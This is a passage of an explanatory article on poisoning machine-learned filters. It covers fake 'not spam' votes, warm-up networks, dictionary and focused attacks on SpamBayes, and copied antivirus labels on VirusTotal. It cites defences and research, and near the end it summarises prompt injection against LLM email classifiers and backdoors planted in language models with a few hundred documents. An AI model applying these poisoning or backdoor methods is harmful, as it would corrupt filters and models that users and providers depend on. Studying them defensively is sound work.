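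Suppose a spammer has 20 sending addresses and 1,000 hijacked accounts, each of which votes for five of the addresses. Two accounts share three or more addresses about 7 percent of the time, so each account has lines to about 73 others. Because *d* is far above 1, nearly all of the 1,000 accounts end up in one group, although none has cast more votes than an honest user. The spammer could spread the votes over more addresses to weaken the pattern, but each address would then get fewer votes and its reputation would improve less.

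False positives arise because real users don't choose at random. If a filter wrongly files a popular newsletter as spam, thousands of subscribers may mark it "not spam", and if the newsletter goes out from several addresses, those subscribers will form a group too. A practical method has to discount popular senders or check each group against other evidence.

Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17 percent, but their abstract does not specify what this is a percentage of. If it is the share of the 1.1 million flagged accounts that were honest, the method wrongly flagged about 1,900 of them. If it is the share of all honest accounts that the method flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would have wrongly flagged 170,000, or about 15 percent of the 1.1 million. They also call the method nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods at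 finding bots that send spam from compromised accounts. That probably means it found nearly ten times as many accounts, but "effective" could also include accuracy.

### Hired clickers and hijacked accounts

The Hotmail scheme needed money for accounts and labour. According to the complaint, Moula sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, a million would cost $15,000. DeCaptcher's prices started at $2 per thousand puzzles. Nobody has published what the clickers earned, but a click is no more work than a puzzle, so the puzzle price gives a rough idea. At $2 per thousand, 200,000 clicks a day would cost $400. That is cheap for a bulk mailer, though the scheme also needed somebody to recruit and supervise the clickers.

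Voting from hijacked accounts takes almost no labour once the software works. According to Ramachandran's thesis, botnets were sending over 90 percent of all spam, so many spammers already had access to the infected computers and could add the votes with little extra effort. The accounts are harder to replace, because the spammer has to steal each one and loses it when the owner changes the password.

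The two methods leave different traces. Millions of new accounts produce a surge of sign-ups, and most of them will receive little except the spam they are meant to mark as "not spam". A business that hires people, buys accounts and writes to Microsoft's support staff also leaves witnesses and records, which may help explain how Microsoft could name three men and their companies in its complaint. A hijacked account has a genuine history and real correspondents, and if it has reported spam honestly, a provider that gives more weight to reliable reporters will trust its false votes more. Tracing those votes leads to the account's owner, who is a victim. The 2011 study counted suspicious accounts, but its abstract names no spammers.

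A provider should therefore treat the accounts differently once it finds them. It can close a spammer's own accounts without hurting anyone. Closing a hijacked account locks a customer out of their mail, so the provider would do better to make the owner reset the password and ignore the account's votes until then. Ignoring votes also does the least harm if the provider mistakes an honest user for a spammer, because the user loses only a small say in what the filter learns and will probably never notice.

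## False "not spam" reports at Gmail and paid warm-up networks

Years after the Hotmail lawsuit, spammers were also reporting their own mail as "not spam" at Gmail. Elie Bursztein, then Google's Anti-Abuse Research Lead, disclosed this in a few sentences of *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web* (Bursztein and Goodfellow, 2018). Some companies openly sell something similar. They connect a sender's address to a network of mailboxes that open its messages and move them out of the spam folder.

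### The Gmail attempts of 2017 and 2018

In April 2018 Bursztein gave a talk on fighting abuse with machine learning at the RSA security conference, then turned it into four blog posts. Bursztein wrote in the last post that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

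The post gives almost no other details. It omits how many accounts took part, how many reports they sent, how long each attempt lasted and how Google recognised it. Bursztein deliberately left out technical details to keep the post readable for non-experts, and he also advises companies in it to give attackers as little feedback as possible.

Bursztein also doesn't say in the post whether the false reports changed the filter. He wrote only of "attempts" and of spammers "trying", so citing the episode as a successful poisoning of Gmail goes beyond the evidence. The post doesn't show that the attempts failed either. Google must have noticed them at some point, perhaps before it trained on the reports, or perhaps only after spam had started reaching inboxes. The count excludes any attempts Google never noticed.

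Even if the false reports affected part of the filter, Gmail may still have filed the mail as spam. According to the same post, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some techniques that Bursztein kept secret. False reports might have raised a sender's reputation while the deep learning classifier still classified the message as spam.

It is also unclear where the spammers got the accounts. Gmail accounts were already expensive in 2012. Hearn (2012), in slides for the talk *Abuse at scale*, put the usual price of phone-verified accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand and judged that this made bulk spam uneconomic. Stealing accounts had become harder too. Attackers had at one point been logging in to more than 100,000 accounts a day with other people's passwords, but Hearn reported that Google had largely wiped out hijacking through the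 Gmail website. The difficulty of getting accounts fits Bursztein's remark that the attempts came from the most advanced groups.

But an account that costs too much to use for sending spam may still be cheap enough to use for "not spam" votes. Any recipient can report an account that sends spam, whereas nobody outside Google sees how an account votes.

Hearn's slides also cover the complaints that people and companies sent to Google's abuse address, which arrived at more than 40 a second. Individual reports varied so much in quality that they were useful only in aggregate, and people frequently gamed the reporting systems. Combining many reports helps against careless reporters, whose mistakes tend to cancel out, but much less against a spammer with thousands of accounts, whose false reports all err in the same direction.

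### How a warm-up network works

Companies that sell "email warm-up" have described their methods in much more detail than Google has described the attempts on its filter. They serve senders with new addresses or domains, who face a real problem. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, explains in *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026) that filters treat an unknown domain much like a bad one because it has no record of good behaviour. The group recommends warming the domain gradually, starting with a few messages to people who asked for them and raising the volume over about six weeks while watching for complaints. This gives mailbox providers time to see how real recipients react.

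A customer connects a mailbox to a warm-up service, which sends messages from it to other mailboxes that the service can control, instead of to real recipients. Warmy, one such service, says its network always reads these messages and marks them as important. If a message lands in the spam folder, Warmy takes it out. WarmInbox simulates opens, clicks and replies every business day.

The mailboxes in the network often belong to other customers. GMass, which sells a tool for sending mass email from Gmail, had more than 80,000 accounts in its warm-up system at any given time. These accounts both sent and received the warm-up mail, so customers in effect cast favourable votes for one another's mail. The owners had agreed to take part, unlike the owners of the hijacked accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues studied.

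When a warm-up network moves a message out of the spam folder, it gives the filter the same false label as a spammer's "not spam" click. Opens and replies are less direct evidence, but they may count too. GMass says, without explaining how it knows, that Gmail tests a sender by putting some copies of a campaign in inboxes and others in spam folders. It says more of the next campaign reaches inboxes if people open and answer the inbox copies or move the spam-folder copies to the inbox.

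Warm-up can also lower a sender's complaint rate. Since 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3 percent. Al Iverson, who writes about email delivery at Spam Resource (2025), notes that this kind of measure is hard on people who send small amounts of unsolicited mail, because even a few complaints make a high percentage. If a company sends 100 sales messages a day and gets one complaint, its rate is 1 percent. If it also sends 234 warm-up messages to mailboxes that never complain, the rate falls to one in 334, just under the limit. This works only if Google counts the warm-up messages. If Suped is right that the spam rate covers mail delivered to the inboxes of engaged recipients, mailboxes that open everything might well count as engaged.

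### Google's rules and how it enforces them

GMass announced in January 2023 that it would close its warm-up system on the 31st. A couple of months earlier, Google had told the company to shut the system down or lose access to the Gmail API, which lets outside programs read and send a user's mail. GMass needed that access for its main product. It also gave two lesser reasons, that its service was no better than its rivals' and that it had always been hard to keep running. It admitted that Google's demand was understandable, since warm-up systems strain Google's systems "in service of fooling their systems".

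Other sellers reported similar demands. Saleshandy received a notice that its service violated Google's terms, and Growbots wrote that Google required companies to disable warm-up to keep their API access. Both stopped offering warm-up for Gmail but continued it for other providers. Growbots' list of these included Outlook, which suggests that Microsoft had made no such demand.

The sellers disagree about how far Google's ban goes. Growbots says it covers tools that connect through the API. GMass understood that Google did not want warm-up "taking place at all", so it decided against switching to IMAP, an older, clunkier way for programs to read mail. It expected Google to block such workarounds soon. lemwarm, a rival, had already switched to IMAP in August 2022 and carried on.

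Google's published rules are less explicit than its demands. Its policy for developers forbids applications that use multiple accounts to "circumvent filters and spam", which fits warm-up networks but doesn't name them. Google also forbids applications that send unsolicited commercial mail. The Gmail Program Policies, updated in November 2025, ban automating Gmail in a way that "misleads or deceives users", though a seller could argue that warm-up misleads only the filter. Under its *Spam and abuse policy in Gmail*, Google can suspend a single user, or an organisation's whole account if the problem extends across its domain.

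The workarounds remain open, although GMass predicted that Google would soon close them. Warmy's guide to warm-up tools for Gmail in 2026 lists seven, including Warmy itself and lemwarm. In a Google Workspace Marketplace listing updated in November 2025, WarmInbox advertises that it builds a sender's reputation by "simulating real email activity". This seems to conflict with Google's developer policy. Google's threat works best against a company like GMass, which has another product to lose. A company that sells only warm-up and connects by IMAP has less reason to give in.

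### Objections from anti-abuse groups

Spamhaus treats warm-up as part of the cold email business, in which senders write to people they have no prior relationship with. According to Spamhaus, cold emailers collect addresses from sites such as LinkedIn, use language models to reword one message many times, and send it from throwaway domains that resemble the company's main domain. Warm-up tools and fake engagement help this mail get past spam filters. Spamhaus considers both the users and the enablers of these practices to be spamming, even where the messages are legal.

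In November 2025, M3AAWG (2025) published its position on cold email, which condemned unsolicited messages that imitate personal, one-to-one correspondence. The position also condemns simulating subscribers' engagement, according to Harper (2026) in *Issue #259* of the newsletter *All About Email*. M3AAWG's members include Google, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo, as Iverson notes, so the group includes the companies that run the largest filters. In August 2026, M3AAWG's guide for senders added that artificial warming is not recommended "and may be illegal", but the guide does not specify a law.

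On September 3, 2026, Validity, a company that sells email software to marketers, launched Heatwave, a blocklist of more than a million domains that showed signs of artificial warming. The number suggests that the practice remained common after Google's demands, although a single customer may use many domains. Some companies don't know they are on the list, because a subcontractor warmed domains on their behalf. Validity says that Comcast and Spamhaus are among the organisations using or evaluating the list. Tom Bartel, Validity's senior vice president for data, chairs the board of M3AAWG, one of the groups that condemned warm-up.

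Harper explains that Heatwave records a domain's past artificial warming separately from any current cold emailing, and that the warming record doesn't expire when the warming stops. Validity removes the record only if it was wrong. But each mail provider decides what to do with a listed domain, and Iverson (Spam Resource, 2026) saw no sign that Google or Microsoft had immediately adopted Heatwave.

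### Whether warm-up works, and how it shows

GMass wrote that warm-up "made a difference for cold emailers" but was never a complete solution. The company had reason to praise a service it had run and to reassure customers who were losing it. Iverson hears from one or two senders a week whose reputation got worse after they used warm-up or outreach services. This sample leaves out satisfied customers, who have no reason to ask for help.

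Companies that sell ordinary email delivery argue that filters can recognise warm-up networks. Mailgun's *Email warm-up tools promise a shortcut* says that mailbox providers are increasingly good at telling simulated engagement from real engagement. Resend's *Do You Need a Warmup Service?* describes some of the signs: repetitive activity, no complaints, and engagement that collapses when the automation stops. It adds that providers may have reclaimed some accounts in a network, in which case warm-up mail to them looks just like mail to a spam trap.

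The votes may also reveal a network, but only after a while. The rule from the invented example in the previous section joins two accounts if both have voted "not spam" on mail from at least three of the same senders. Suppose that a network has 80,000 mailboxes, the size of GMass's, and that each has voted "not spam" on mail from 40 other members chosen at random. The rule joins each mailbox to only 0.09 others on average, so no large group forms. If each has voted for 100 members, the average rises to about 22, and nearly the whole network falls into one group. A warm-up network can hide for longer than one spammer's voters because it spreads its votes over all its customers.

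### The sellers' defence

Sellers of warm-up services argue that honest senders need their help. Darren Blumenfeld of InboxAlly, in *Dangers of using automated email warmup services* (updated in 2026), claims that over 20 percent of all email ends up in spam or never arrives, even when "good" senders follow best practices. M3AAWG's guide supports part of this argument by acknowledging that filters treat new domains as suspicious before anyone has misused them. The argument is strongest for a newsletter that Gmail wrongly files as spam and that too few subscribers mark as "not spam". A warm-up network could then use false evidence to move the filter towards the correct classification.

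The network's mailboxes open every message they get through the service and move it out of spam, whoever the customer is, so their votes don't show whether real recipients want the mail. A filter that trusts these votes can't tell an honest newsletter from a spammer who bought the same subscription. An honest sender can instead write first to the subscribers most likely to be interested and increase volume slowly. That takes weeks, and it doesn't work for someone whose recipients never asked for the mail.

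Many customers of warm-up networks send cold email. GMass called warm-up a useful shortcut "for all of us in the cold email game", and Google bans unsolicited commercial mail from Gmail, even from respectable companies. M3AAWG describes cold emailers as "otherwise legitimate, identifiable senders", which may be fair to the companies, but their recipients still didn't ask for the mail.

InboxAlly's *GMass Email Warm-Up Shutdown & The Best Alternatives* offers another defence, that InboxAlly uses real people to engage with the mail. This may make the activity harder to detect, but even a real person's vote is misleading if that person doesn't care about the mail. Microsoft accused the Hotmail defendants of hiring people too.

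Dimitar Petkov, whose agency runs warm-up on every mailbox it builds for clients, makes a more modest claim. Petkov (2026), in *Email Warmup Services in 2026*, writes that warm-up does one narrow job well, giving a mailbox that has never sent anything a "plausible sending history". Sellers also offer it to fix spam placement or rescue a domain that has already drawn complaints, which Petkov thinks it does badly. M3AAWG still objects to the narrow job, because the history is plausible only as long as the filter can't tell who produced it.

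## Poisoning a spam filter through the words in messages

An attacker can poison a spam filter with messages that are correctly labeled as spam. Suppose the attacker sends spam full of a rival firm's product names, and the recipient marks it as spam. The filter then counts the product names as signs of spam too, and may later block genuine mail from the rival. The attacker needs no false "not spam" clicks and no accounts at the victim's mail provider.

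A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described this attack by June 29, 2004, when Boing Boing (2004) quoted it. Spammers were already filling messages with "word salad", strings of innocent words meant to make spam look legitimate. According to the post, a spammer could add one chosen word to these strings, and recipients would then teach their own filters to treat it as a sign of spam. This would work badly on words already common in the victim's wanted mail, but it might work on a word about to become common, such as "Fahrenheit" just before Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out.

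### How SpamBayes scores a word

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how well such attacks work on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They published the results in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in wanted mail.

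Let *a* be the share of spam training messages that contain a word, and *b* the share of wanted training messages that contain it. The raw score is

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A word seen only in spam scores 1, a word seen only in wanted mail scores 0, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5. Because one or two messages are thin evidence, SpamBayes pulls the score of a rare word towards a neutral value *x*:

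*f* = (*s* × *x* + *n* × *P*) / (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets the weight of the neutral value *x*. SpamBayes used 0.5 for *x* and 0.45 for *s*.

Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 wanted messages, and the word "tender" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the wanted ones. Then *a* is 0.001, *b* is 0.01, *P* is 0.091 and *f* is 0.094, so "tender" is good evidence that a message is wanted. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word has now appeared in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, so *a* rises to 0.0208 while *b* stays at 0.01. *P* and *f* both rise to 0.675, and the filter now counts "tender" as evidence of spam.

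The same 101 messages have very different effects on other words:

| Word's history before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| In 2,000 wanted and 500 spam messages | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| In 50 wanted and 5 spam messages | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Never seen | 0.50 | 0.998 |

As the Princeton post predicted, the score of the word that the victim's correspondents use all the time hardly changes. But a single attack message raises a new word's score from 0.5 to 0.84, regardless of inbox size, because *P* is 1 for any word that has appeared only in spam.

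To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, explained that gibberish therefore has no effect on the score, though it does bloat the database. The program combines the remaining *k* scores with a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

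*H* = 1 − *F*(−2 × sum of ln *f*)

*S* = 1 − *F*(−2 × sum of ln(1 − *f*))

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

*F* is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. *H* is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and *S* is close to 1 when they look like wanted mail, usually called "ham". SpamBayes classifies a message as spam if *I* is above 0.9, ham if *I* is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, "unsure" covers both messages unlike anything in the training mail and messages that look like spam and ham at once.

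If a message contains ten words with the same history as "tender" and nothing else that affects its score, the attack raises that score from almost 0 to about 0.84. The filter then classifies the message as unsure instead of clearly wanted.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and that the filter always trained on the attack messages as spam. They also assumed an organisation that pools all its users' mail and retrains the filter regularly, perhaps once a week.

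Under these formulas, adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word the victim might receive. An English dictionary is a fair approximation of that set.

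The test mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, largely from the archive of the energy company Enron. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages that each contained either 98,568 dictionary words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 messages with the Usenet words, 1 percent of the training set, made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of wanted mail.

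At that point most people would be better off without the filter, which may be what a spammer wants. The attack directly harms wanted mail, but victims also see more spam when they have to search the spam folder for that mail or when they turn the filter off.

The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2 percent, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, so at 1 percent it still contained about three times as many. A mail administrator who looked at message sizes would almost certainly notice the attack. Nelson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

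### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about one expected message can use far fewer words in the spam. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing company, its products and its employees. Bids often follow a common template, which makes the rest of the wording easier to guess.

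To test this, they trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and picked 20 wanted messages at random as targets. They then added 300 attack messages, or 6 percent of the inbox (the paper gives 16 percent, apparently by mistake), and varied how many of the target's words the attacker had guessed. With only 30 percent of the words, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60 percent of the targets. A well-informed attacker succeeded about 90 percent of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words, the attack succeeded on 32 percent of the targets.

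The percentages are rough because there were only twenty targets, but the scores show why partial guesses work. A poisoned word's score rises a lot, while the score of a word the attacker left out falls only slightly, because the extra spam reduces the share of spam that contains it. Wrong guesses therefore barely weaken the attack. In the invented inbox above, a word with the same history as "tender" that the attacker did not use would go from 0.094 to 0.093.

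Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), covers the same experiments and concludes more broadly that what attackers know determines which attacks they can carry out. A competitor in the victim's trade is likely to know more of the victim's vocabulary than a bulk spammer does.

### Two defences and their gaps

Nelson and colleagues tried to screen out harmful messages before the filter learned from them, using a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each new message, RONI draws 20 messages from the training pool. It trains one filter on those 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compares how well the two filters classify 50 other messages, half of them spam. It does this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if adding it makes the results much worse.

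Each dictionary message, when added to the training data, reduced the number of wanted emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cutoff between those numbers caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. With far more than 120 messages, some ordinary spam would presumably exceed the cutoff, but that matters little because the filter would lose only a few training examples.

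RONI did not catch the focused attack. A focused message makes the filter more likely to misclassify a bid that hasn't arrived yet, so the filter still performs as well as before on RONI's 50 test messages. Nelson and colleagues left this as an open problem.

They also tried moving the cutoffs, because poisoning raises the scores of both spam and wanted mail, and spam might still score higher even when 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate the two. They trained the filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and chose new cutoffs from the results. Under the dictionary attack, SpamBayes then never classified wanted mail as spam, and put only a moderate amount in the unsure category. But it also put nearly all the spam in that category, even when the attacker controlled just 1 percent of the training set, so the user would have to sort that spam by hand.

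Justin Mason, a spam researcher, posted the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list and suggested that RONI might be worth building in to stop the less targeted attack (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). Van Gasse (2008, *interesting paper*) replied that choosing training messages by hand in Outlook already amounted to something like RONI.

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) describes a later defence that leaves the attack messages in the training set. It protects a simpler relative of SpamBayes by allowing for two kinds of spam, each with its own word frequencies. In its experiments, accuracy stayed near 90 percent with as many as 100,000 attack messages, because almost all of them were assigned to the second kind and left the word frequencies of ordinary spam unchanged. An unprotected filter deteriorated quickly beyond 20,000. These attacks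 used lists of thousands of words, which look quite unlike ordinary spam, so a few messages aimed at one bid would be harder to separate.

### Keeping voting invitations out of the inbox

*Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) applied the same effect to elections. Its example was Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. Helios lets voters check that it counted their ballots correctly, but it sends invitations and passwords by ordinary email. Voters who never see the invitation can't vote, and Helios does nothing when someone doesn't vote.

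The invitations follow a public template, so an attacker can guess most of the words. Jonker and colleagues wrote 50 attack messages of 115 words each, alternating words from Helios's emails with words typical of spam. They trained Bogofilter, a free program that learns in much the same way as SpamBayes, on mail from the Enron collection. After each attack message, they checked how Bogofilter scored 12 genuine Helios emails from four fictional elections. In one set of tests, which started from 11,000 ordinary messages, the scores climbed steeply after only a few attack messages. Even when Bogofilter was trained on the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages sometimes pushed a genuine election email past the 99 percent score at which Bogofilter calls a message spam.

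Bogofilter also has an optional setting that trains it on its own classifications. With this on, the attack works without the victim clicking anything. The filter classifies the attack messages as spam, learns from them, and becomes more likely to classify messages that mention Helios as spam.

Jonker and colleagues tested the attack's feasibility on a laptop, and they acknowledge what a real attack would require. The attacker must know who the voters are and roughly what the invitations will say, and the filter must train on all the attack messages as spam. Voters must also fail to notice the missing invitation, and officials must not tell them to check their spam folders. Officials could easily counter the attack by giving that advice or by texting voters when the invitations go out, and voters could exempt the election's address from filtering.

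Jonker and colleagues did not try the attack on Gmail because they feared that even their crude messages might teach its shared filter to block invitations to real Helios elections. The worry is reasonable, but 50 messages would be a tiny part of Gmail's training data, and Gmail also considers who sent a message. An organisation's own filter is a more plausible target, since a successful attack would block the invitations for everyone there.

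### Whether spammers did it

Programmers call filters of this kind Bayesian, after Bayes' theorem, which relates the chance of a word given spam to the chance of spam given the word. By the mid-2000s, companies that sold filters disagreed about whether spammers could poison them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, an article in Virus Bulletin, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that the answers depended on what each company sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products weren't Bayesian, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that it had little or no effect. Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filters, argued that spammers couldn't know which words, such as the names of friends, were innocent for each recipient. Graham-Cumming wasn't neutral either, because he had worked on POPFile, a Bayesian filter.

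Much of what people called poisoning was evasion, in which spammers added innocent words to get a message past the filter. In published tests, random words mostly failed, but words chosen as typical of wanted mail sometimes worked. The most effective attacks used feedback on which messages had got through, which a mail program could cut off by not loading remote images.

In an earlier experiment, in 2004, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd did corrupt a filter's training, by adding common English words to the spam they trained it on. In two tests, the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent and from 94 to 84 percent. The experiment came four years before the SpamBayes paper, whose attack the NIST taxonomy treats as the first poisoning attack on a spam filter. Mason later recommended RONI to the SpamBayes list.

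Graham-Cumming then tested a new method, flooding the filter with spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. This increases the number of spam messages but not the number that contain a word such as "Viagra", so *a*, as defined above, falls for every real spam word. The filter trained on its own verdicts, as Bogofilter can. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising wanted mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning "is real, but either impractical or defeatable".

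Five months later, Graham-Cumming and Olivier Guillion reported in Virus Bulletin's *Spam Bulletin* (2006) that a single-word attack could "blind" POPFile. Sunbelt, which used Bayesian filtering in its desktop product but not its server product, called the matter a "fairly quiet debate" in its blog post *What is the effect of Bayesian poisoning?* On the Linux kernel mailing list, Linus Torvalds wrote that the Bayesian approach was trivial to get around. Graham-Cumming replied in *Spam, bogofilter, etc* (2006) by asking whether Torvalds had followed any of the research.

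Records of what spammers sent suggest that they were trying to evade filters rather than poison them. *More spam for your inbox* (Zdrnja, February 2006) describes messages of only a couple of words with a ZIP archive attached, which gave a Bayesian filter almost nothing to score. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) counts 186 messages in a collection of real mail in which the senders had broken up suspicious words with characters that the reader couldn't see. Only 23 messages had hidden words inserted into their sentences, and none of those dated from after 2011. Word salad may well have damaged some people's filters as a side effect, but none of these accounts describes a spammer mailing out dictionaries to ruin a filter.

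Spammers had little reason to poison filters this way. They want their own message in millions of inboxes, and wrecking filters one organisation at a time is an indirect way to do that. A large provider would also be hard to poison. If Google trained on one day of the spam that Gmail blocks, supplying 1 percent of it would take about 140 million messages, each as long as a dictionary.

The lack of cases is weaker evidence about the focused attack. Those with a motive are rivals, stalkers or people meddling in an election, and the victim sees only some odd spam and later doesn't receive a message. Jonker and colleagues point out that the attack could run slowly and leave no visible trace.

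### What recent studies find

Researchers still test poisoning on small, old-fashioned filters. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages from 1999. Its method may create training points that no real email could produce, so it shows the worst case rather than what a sender could do. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), ten changes to a set of 979 text messages were enough to attack what a spam classifier had learned about the word "send". The changes were deletions and copies of messages, and an outside contributor can't delete other people's messages.

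In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) use the term data poisoning for a test in which they trained two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, on one collection of messages and tested them on another. Models trained on a linguistics mailing list were 70 to 78 percent accurate on Enron mail, compared with about 98 percent or more for models trained on Enron mail. Nobody planted anything in the training data, so the results show that the filters handle unfamiliar mail badly, not that an attacker can corrupt them.

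In their evasion test, every spam message got through when eleven words typical of Enron's wanted mail, such as "kaminski" and "enrononline", were placed at the start. But the models read at most 32 tokens of each message, and a language model splits rare names like these into several tokens each, so the added words probably left little room for the spam itself. The words made little difference at the end of messages, where the cutoff would usually have removed them.

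Newer models can classify email without training on users' labels. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing with over 90 percent accuracy when given suitable instructions. A model used this way doesn't learn from the messages it classifies, so dictionary spam can't poison it. But it is vulnerable to prompt injection, a form of evasion in which the attacker puts text in the email that the model treats as an instruction.

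Correct labels offer little protection once a provider trains a language model on reported mail. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers for film reviews and hate speech in which the attacker left every label correct and used a writing style as the trigger. On one set of film reviews, poisoning 1 or 2 percent of the examples made the backdoor work almost every time, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed around 90 percent. On hate speech, the backdoor worked only about 60 percent of the time, even with 10 percent of the examples poisoned. *SAGE* (2026) explains that such poison is difficult to find because an inspector looking for wrong labels finds none. Likewise, a mail administrator checking spam that a rival had stuffed with product names would find it correctly labeled.

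An attacker might also poison a language model before any mail provider obtains it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the largest trained on far more clean text. A hundred documents were not enough. Success depended on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data. Similarly, one spam message is enough to make SpamBayes treat a new word as a sign of spam, however large the inbox. But the backdoor only made the models produce useless text when the trigger appeared. Getting a filter to pass a particular spammer's mail is a different task, and later training on genuine spam might undo the effect.

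## How one company's malware verdict spreads to others

Mail providers get most of their outside labels from their own users. Antivirus companies can also get labels from competitors through VirusTotal, so an attacker who wants many companies to block a harmless program may not have to fool every one of them.

### From an upload to another company's product

Anyone can send VirusTotal a file through its website, a desktop program, a browser extension or a programming interface for automated uploads. As of 2026, over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services check the submissions, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, and the file reports in VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) list up to 77 engines. Some companies have more than one engine. In 2025, 76 engines came from 72 companies, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025).

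VirusTotal first looks up a submitted file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, to check whether it has already scanned the file. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), it passes the file to the antivirus companies only if it finds no match. Changing one byte changes the hash, so VirusTotal treats an altered copy of a well-known program as new. Some companies supply an engine for VirusTotal to run, and others scan the file on their own servers, according to *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020).

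Each engine either gives the file a malware name, such as "I-Worm.Allaple.gen", or reports nothing. VirusTotal shows the number of detections as a fraction, so 34/72 means 34 of 72 engines flagged the file. The uploader and the participating companies get these results, and paying customers may also get the file itself. Those customers can search the collection and write rules that alert them when a matching file arrives. When VirusTotal's staff switched on a new set of rules, they got the first alerts within minutes. Customers who want to keep a file private can use *Private Scanning*, whose reports stay inside their organisation.

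A company that receives a file with a list of verdicts can analyse the file itself. It can also add a detection because enough other companies have one, or label the file "malicious" and use it to train a classifier. After either of these last two steps, its own engine on VirusTotal may start flagging the file, which raises the count everybody else sees.

A company's customers may not immediately see a warning that its engine gives on VirusTotal. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 companies' VirusTotal engines with their desktop products and found differences in every case. The desktop products tended to raise fewer false alarms and miss more malware. A high number of detections on VirusTotal therefore overstates how many people's computers would block a file.

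VirusTotal can't remove a wrong verdict. If an engine wrongly flags a program, the program's developer has to contact the company behind that engine, and VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* lists the addresses. If 15 companies have copied a mistake, the developer has to write to all 15.

### Labelling by counting

Antivirus companies scanned suspicious files with one another's products long before they did it through VirusTotal. Magnus Kalkuhl, a virus analyst at Kaspersky, thought this was a reasonable starting point. If ten companies call a file a Trojan downloader (a program that fetches other malware), an analyst knows what to look for. But by early 2010, he said, companies were increasingly adding detections because other scanners had them.

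Kalkuhl blamed the magazines that tested antivirus products. A magazine could impress readers with a test of a million files, but nobody could check that many by hand, so testers trusted the source of a file or counted how many scanners flagged it. A product that correctly passed a harmless file lost points if enough competitors had wrongly flagged it, so copying their mistakes improved its score.

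Researchers use the same shortcut to label training data. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal, of which 93 explained how they turned many verdicts into one label. Of those, 82 used a threshold *t*, labeling a file malicious if at least *t* engines flagged it, and 50 of those 82 set *t* to 1. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps for training malware classifiers, comes in eight versions, one for each threshold from 1 to 8. Raising the threshold makes a "malicious" label more reliable but misses more malware, and the gain in reliability is much smaller if the engines copy one another.

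### Kaspersky's test

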